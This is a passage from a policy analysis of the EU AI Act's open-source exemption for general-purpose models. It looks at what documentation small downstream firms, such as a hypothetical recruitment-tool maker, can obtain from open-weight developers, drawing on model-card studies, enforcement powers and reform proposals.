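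Most of the demands that small companies have made concern closed models. The earliest is in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, an undated statement written while lawmakers were still drafting the Act. The Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small technology firms, warned that its members would have no access to a model's source data and could not write full technical documentation without it. It wanted the developers of large models to carry "a fair share of the burden". The statement was about models that firms reach through an API, an online connection to a model running on the developer's own machines. By October 2025 the Alliance was instead arguing for a delay in enforcing the Act.

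ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small app developers, wrote to the AI Office on 22 May 2025. Its letter, *Comments of ACT* (2025), pointed out that a small firm that modifies a model may have no access to its training data or code history, "depending on whether the model is open source and of what type". The firm then cannot tell whether bad behaviour comes from its own changes or from the original model. Yet ACT also wanted providers to share only what was strictly necessary with downstream companies, and it warned that heavy duties on large developers could hurt the small firms that build on their models.

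The German AI Association (2026), which has more than 580 members, asked legislators on 13 March 2026 to stop larger companies from using contracts to push compliance duties onto smaller ones. It did not ask for changes to the open-source exemption.

The most direct complaint about open models comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It drew on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. A small legal technology firm said, "With open-source models, we have no real insight into how they were trained," and that this made compliance extremely difficult in high-risk uses. Hacker and colleagues write that participants raised the problem repeatedly, but they quote only this firm on it, and 15 hand-picked interviews cannot show how common it is. They also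 call open models crucial infrastructure for smaller companies, so the firms that want better documentation would lose a great deal if developers stopped releasing them.

### A recruitment tool built on an exempt model

Suppose a firm of ten people downloads an exempt model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the firm's duties will include accuracy, human oversight and a conformity assessment as well as technical documentation (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). That documentation must explain how the firm integrated the model and how well the whole system performs.

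Teichmann describes a process in which the model's provider gives the firm documentation, and the firm uses it to assess the risks and then writes its own file. The provider of an exempt model does not have to supply all of this documentation. The table compares what the firm needs with what the provider must publish under the Act and the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

| What the firm needs to know | What the exempt provider must publish | What is missing |
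|---|---|---|
| How to connect and run the model | Input and output types, instructions, infrastructure and tools | Little |
| What the model does badly | Capabilities and limitations, with no set format or level of detail | Weaknesses that matter for ranking applicants |
| Where the data came from and how the developers cleaned it | A public summary of the training content | Curation methods, and anything on testing and validation data |
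| How accurate the model is | No evaluation results | Any measured result, unless the developer volunteers one |

The firm can produce some of this information itself by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, thousands of times, and comparing the scores. For this product, the results are better evidence than a general description of the model, whose developer never knew anyone would use it for recruitment. The forklift manufacturer Jungheinrich made the same point to Hacker and colleagues, calling it a "chicken-and-egg problem".

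But the firm's tests will find only the biases it thinks to look for, and they may not show the cause. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance told the same researchers that fairness tests often need sensitive personal data, which EU privacy law restricts.

If this firm used a closed model instead, the provider would have to tell it about the data but would not necessarily have to share any evaluation results, and the firm could not inspect the weights. So the firm mainly loses information about data because of the exemption.

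### Whether Article 25(4) fills the gap

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Hacker and colleagues read the open-source exception as not covering general-purpose models, which would mean that the developer of an exempt model must still sign such an agreement with the recruitment firm.

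Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act requires the agreement but does not oblige the developer to cooperate well after signing it. If the information is poor, the firm has to sue for breach of contract, often in a foreign court. A large developer can also insist on restrictive terms or refuse to deal with a small customer. Hacker and colleagues are inconsistent about whether authorities can punish a failure to conclude an agreement. They write that Article 99(4) allows this, but later propose adding Article 25(4) to the duties punishable under that provision.

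Developers of downloadable models would also find it hard to make the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, because they usually don't know who their users are. A standard licence such as Apache 2.0 is unlikely to serve as that agreement, because it grants rights to use and share the model but doesn't commit the developer to providing any information about it.

Parliament had proposed a stronger rule, which would have required model providers to cooperate when a company built their model directly into a high-risk system. It disappeared when negotiators moved the rules on foundation models into a separate chapter. Article 25(2) still requires cooperation, but only from companies that first put an AI system, rather than a model, on the market.

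### What developers actually publish

The missing right would matter less if open developers published the information anyway. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
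| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The last figure matters least here, even though it looks the worst, because a use policy lists what people may not do with a model and doesn't explain how the model works. A developer can also lose the exemption by adopting a restrictive policy.

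A more relevant figure for the recruitment firm is that only 183 of the 500 cards contained any of the study's keywords on harmful bias or homogenisation. Even that figure overstates how many cards would help the firm, because a card can mention a subject without anyone having measured it. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or the failures observed. Cards also rarely disclose in any standard way whether a model was trained on the outputs of other models, which could pass on those models' faults.

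A cautious firm cannot solve this by choosing a popular model. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. The developer mattered much more: Meta's and Google's cards had many safety keywords, but those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. A qualifying licence is also a poor guide to the quality of the documentation, which is a problem for the exemption. Meta's Llama licence fails the Commission's test, while most of the Qwen models in the sample use Apache 2.0, which passes it.

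The sample includes some models that could not qualify for the exemption, and Chae and colleagues searched for safety terms rather than the items in Annex XII. Their figures therefore don't show what share of exempt models would meet the waived duty.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the whole of Hugging Face for references to the Act, covering about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps as of late September 2026. Two people read the matches and removed the false ones, leaving 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of the total. Of these, 1,012 were model cards. Nearly all the model cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, and some only stated that users were responsible for complying.

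This count is weak evidence about documentation. A model card can describe the training data thoroughly without mentioning the Act, and an exempt developer has little reason to cite duties it doesn't have. Many of the three million model repositories probably hold small or lightly modified models that the rules don't cover. The study is better evidence of how developers understand the law. One owner wrote that the Act sets the threshold of 10^23 operations, but that threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that other developers rely on the open-source exemption without checking that they meet its conditions.

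They also found that only about two thirds of model repositories had a card, and they counted a card as present even if it contained nothing useful. So the near-perfect figure for the top 500 does not hold for less popular models, which small firms may choose because they are specialised or cheap to run.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier study that comes closest to a legal test. In it, Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against Annex IV, which lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document. The cards usually gave technical details but lacked most of the information on safety and interpretability. Annex IV describes a finished product, so a model card could fail this test and still satisfy Annex XII. But the recruitment firm has to write the Annex IV documentation, and the cards would leave it with much of the work. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite Kapitsaki,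 who found that only 3.47% of 11,682 popular dataset cards described their source data.

The claim that weights and model cards suffice is therefore mostly true for running a model and measuring its performance. It is false for training data, because companies can learn little about the data from the weights and developers often write little about it.

### What more paperwork would cost

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide for people who release models, describes the waived duties as "redundant or impractical" for openly shared models. If a company has the weights and can run its own tests, much of the downstream documentation is indeed redundant, except for an account of how the developer cleaned its data.

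Whether describing the data is impractical depends on who has to do it. A company with a legal department can describe its data, but a volunteer project may have nobody to keep the description current, and its members may decide not to publish rather than risk a fine. Chae and colleagues consider the general objection that compulsory disclosure costs a lot and often helps nobody. They reply that the readers of model cards are technically skilled, unlike ordinary consumers reading privacy notices. Their reply addresses the concern that the documents will go unread, but not the burden on the people who have to write them.

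The debate includes few figures. The German AI Association cites a Commission estimate that simplifying the rules will save up to €5 billion by 2029, but the estimate covers a package of changes and gives no separate figure for model documentation. ACT | The App Association gave examples of information that small developers would struggle to supply, including the exact number of data points and how long training took. Both are part of the documentation for regulators.

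Most of the extra work in the downstream documentation would go into describing how the developers curated the data and what they used for testing and validation. This is probably a modest job for developers that kept records, but it could be a large one for those that assembled data from many sources without keeping track. Users of the poorly recorded models are also the ones who most need this information.

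### What a complaint can achieve

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

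So far the AI Office has relied mainly on talking to companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a Q&A in which the Office said it would continue these technical discussions after August 2026 and use its formal powers where those discussions proved insufficient. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

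Downstream companies have had their own complaints channel since 31 July 2026. The European Commission asks them to identify themselves, explain why they count as downstream providers and give enough information for it to assess the alleged breach. It promises to examine complaints confidentially but sets no deadline for a decision.

The recruitment firm cannot win a complaint that an exempt developer has withheld the Annex XII information. It has a better chance if it argues that the developer is not exempt, for example because the licence restricts commercial use or the published information omits the model's limitations. A company building on Mistral Large 4, whose licence appears to fail the Commission's test, could ask Mistral for the downstream documentation and complain if Mistral refused.

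Licences are public, so a small firm can make this argument without inside knowledge. Showing that a model had crossed the threshold for systemic risk would be much harder, since developers often don't disclose how much compute they used for training. The firm can also complain if an exempt developer has no copyright policy or has not published its training summary.

The channel does not cover Article 25(4), so a firm whose supplier refuses to sign an agreement has to take the matter elsewhere.

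### Models from outside the EU

Many of the open models that European companies can download come from China. Alibaba's Qwen models alone made up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied. Qwen models under Apache 2.0 can qualify for the exemption if they meet the other conditions. Alibaba has a separate usage policy, which the model cards don't mention, and Chae and colleagues think it may conflict with the licence. DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to some of its models, so their exemption depends on whether the Commission considers the restrictions proportionate. The licence terms of Moonshot's Kimi K3 should disqualify it.

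Moonshot must appoint a representative in the EU for Kimi K3, while Alibaba need not appoint one for a qualifying Qwen model, even though more European companies may be using it. Mistral needs no representative for any model because it is based in France. Apertus's Swiss developers are outside the EU, so they would need one unless their model qualifies for the waiver.

In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that the EU has almost no leverage over foreign developers who give their models away, because they may have no assets in Europe to seize and no European sales to lose. He compares them to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines.

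The argument is strongest for a developer that does no business in Europe, and weaker for one that sells cloud services or hosted access there. Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97% of Chinese open models use permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data, and he treats the low disclosure rate as a failure to meet the exemption's legal definition. This is wrong, because the definition doesn't require developers to release their data. He also gives no source for the figures.

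Requiring a representative would have little effect on a developer willing to ignore fines, since it could ignore that duty too. The requirement would matter more for developers that want to comply, because the AI Office would have a contact in the EU. The recruitment firm would gain little directly.

### Proposals between full exemption and full duty

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models. Developers would state which other models or synthetic data they used to build theirs, how they trained it to behave safely, and how it performed under realistic misuse. The card is designed to fit the Commission's documentation form, so a developer that lost the exemption could reuse the work. But the card would be voluntary, and the developers who now document their models least have the least reason to adopt it. Chae and colleagues also propose a companion license,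 a version of Apache 2.0 with a built-in use policy. Developers who used it could lose the exemption if its restrictions went beyond what the Commission allows.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would have platforms do the work. Hugging Face could automatically check whether a repository needs documentation under the Act, tell the owner what is missing and offer a template. This would help volunteers most, since they are the least likely to have read the law. However, an automated check can detect an empty section more easily than a misleading one.

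Hacker and colleagues want binding changes. They would limit the exemption to small and medium-sized developers, so a company like Alibaba or Meta would have to document even its openly licensed models. This addresses the concern that documentation duties would deter small developers from releasing models, but those developers would still not have to provide documentation to firms that build on their models. Hacker and colleagues also consider the Annex XII information essential for companies using open models.

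They also suggest a voluntary repository where providers deposit the original version of each model. If a modified model caused harm, a court could compare it with the original and see which company introduced the fault. If a provider had not deposited its model, the court would presume that the original was defective unless the provider showed otherwise. The repository would help users of closed models more than users of open ones, who can keep their own copy of the weights and make the comparison themselves. It would also provide no information about the training data.

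Their proposal to extend Article 25(2) comes closest to providing what the recruitment firm lacks. When a company built a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the model's provider would have to disclose known failures and training-data information relevant to bias, and give the company reasonable access for testing. Regulators could enforce this duty, unlike the contract under Article 25(4). Providers could avoid the duty by prohibiting high-risk uses, but an open developer that did so would risk failing the Commission's licence test and then having to provide full documentation to everyone.
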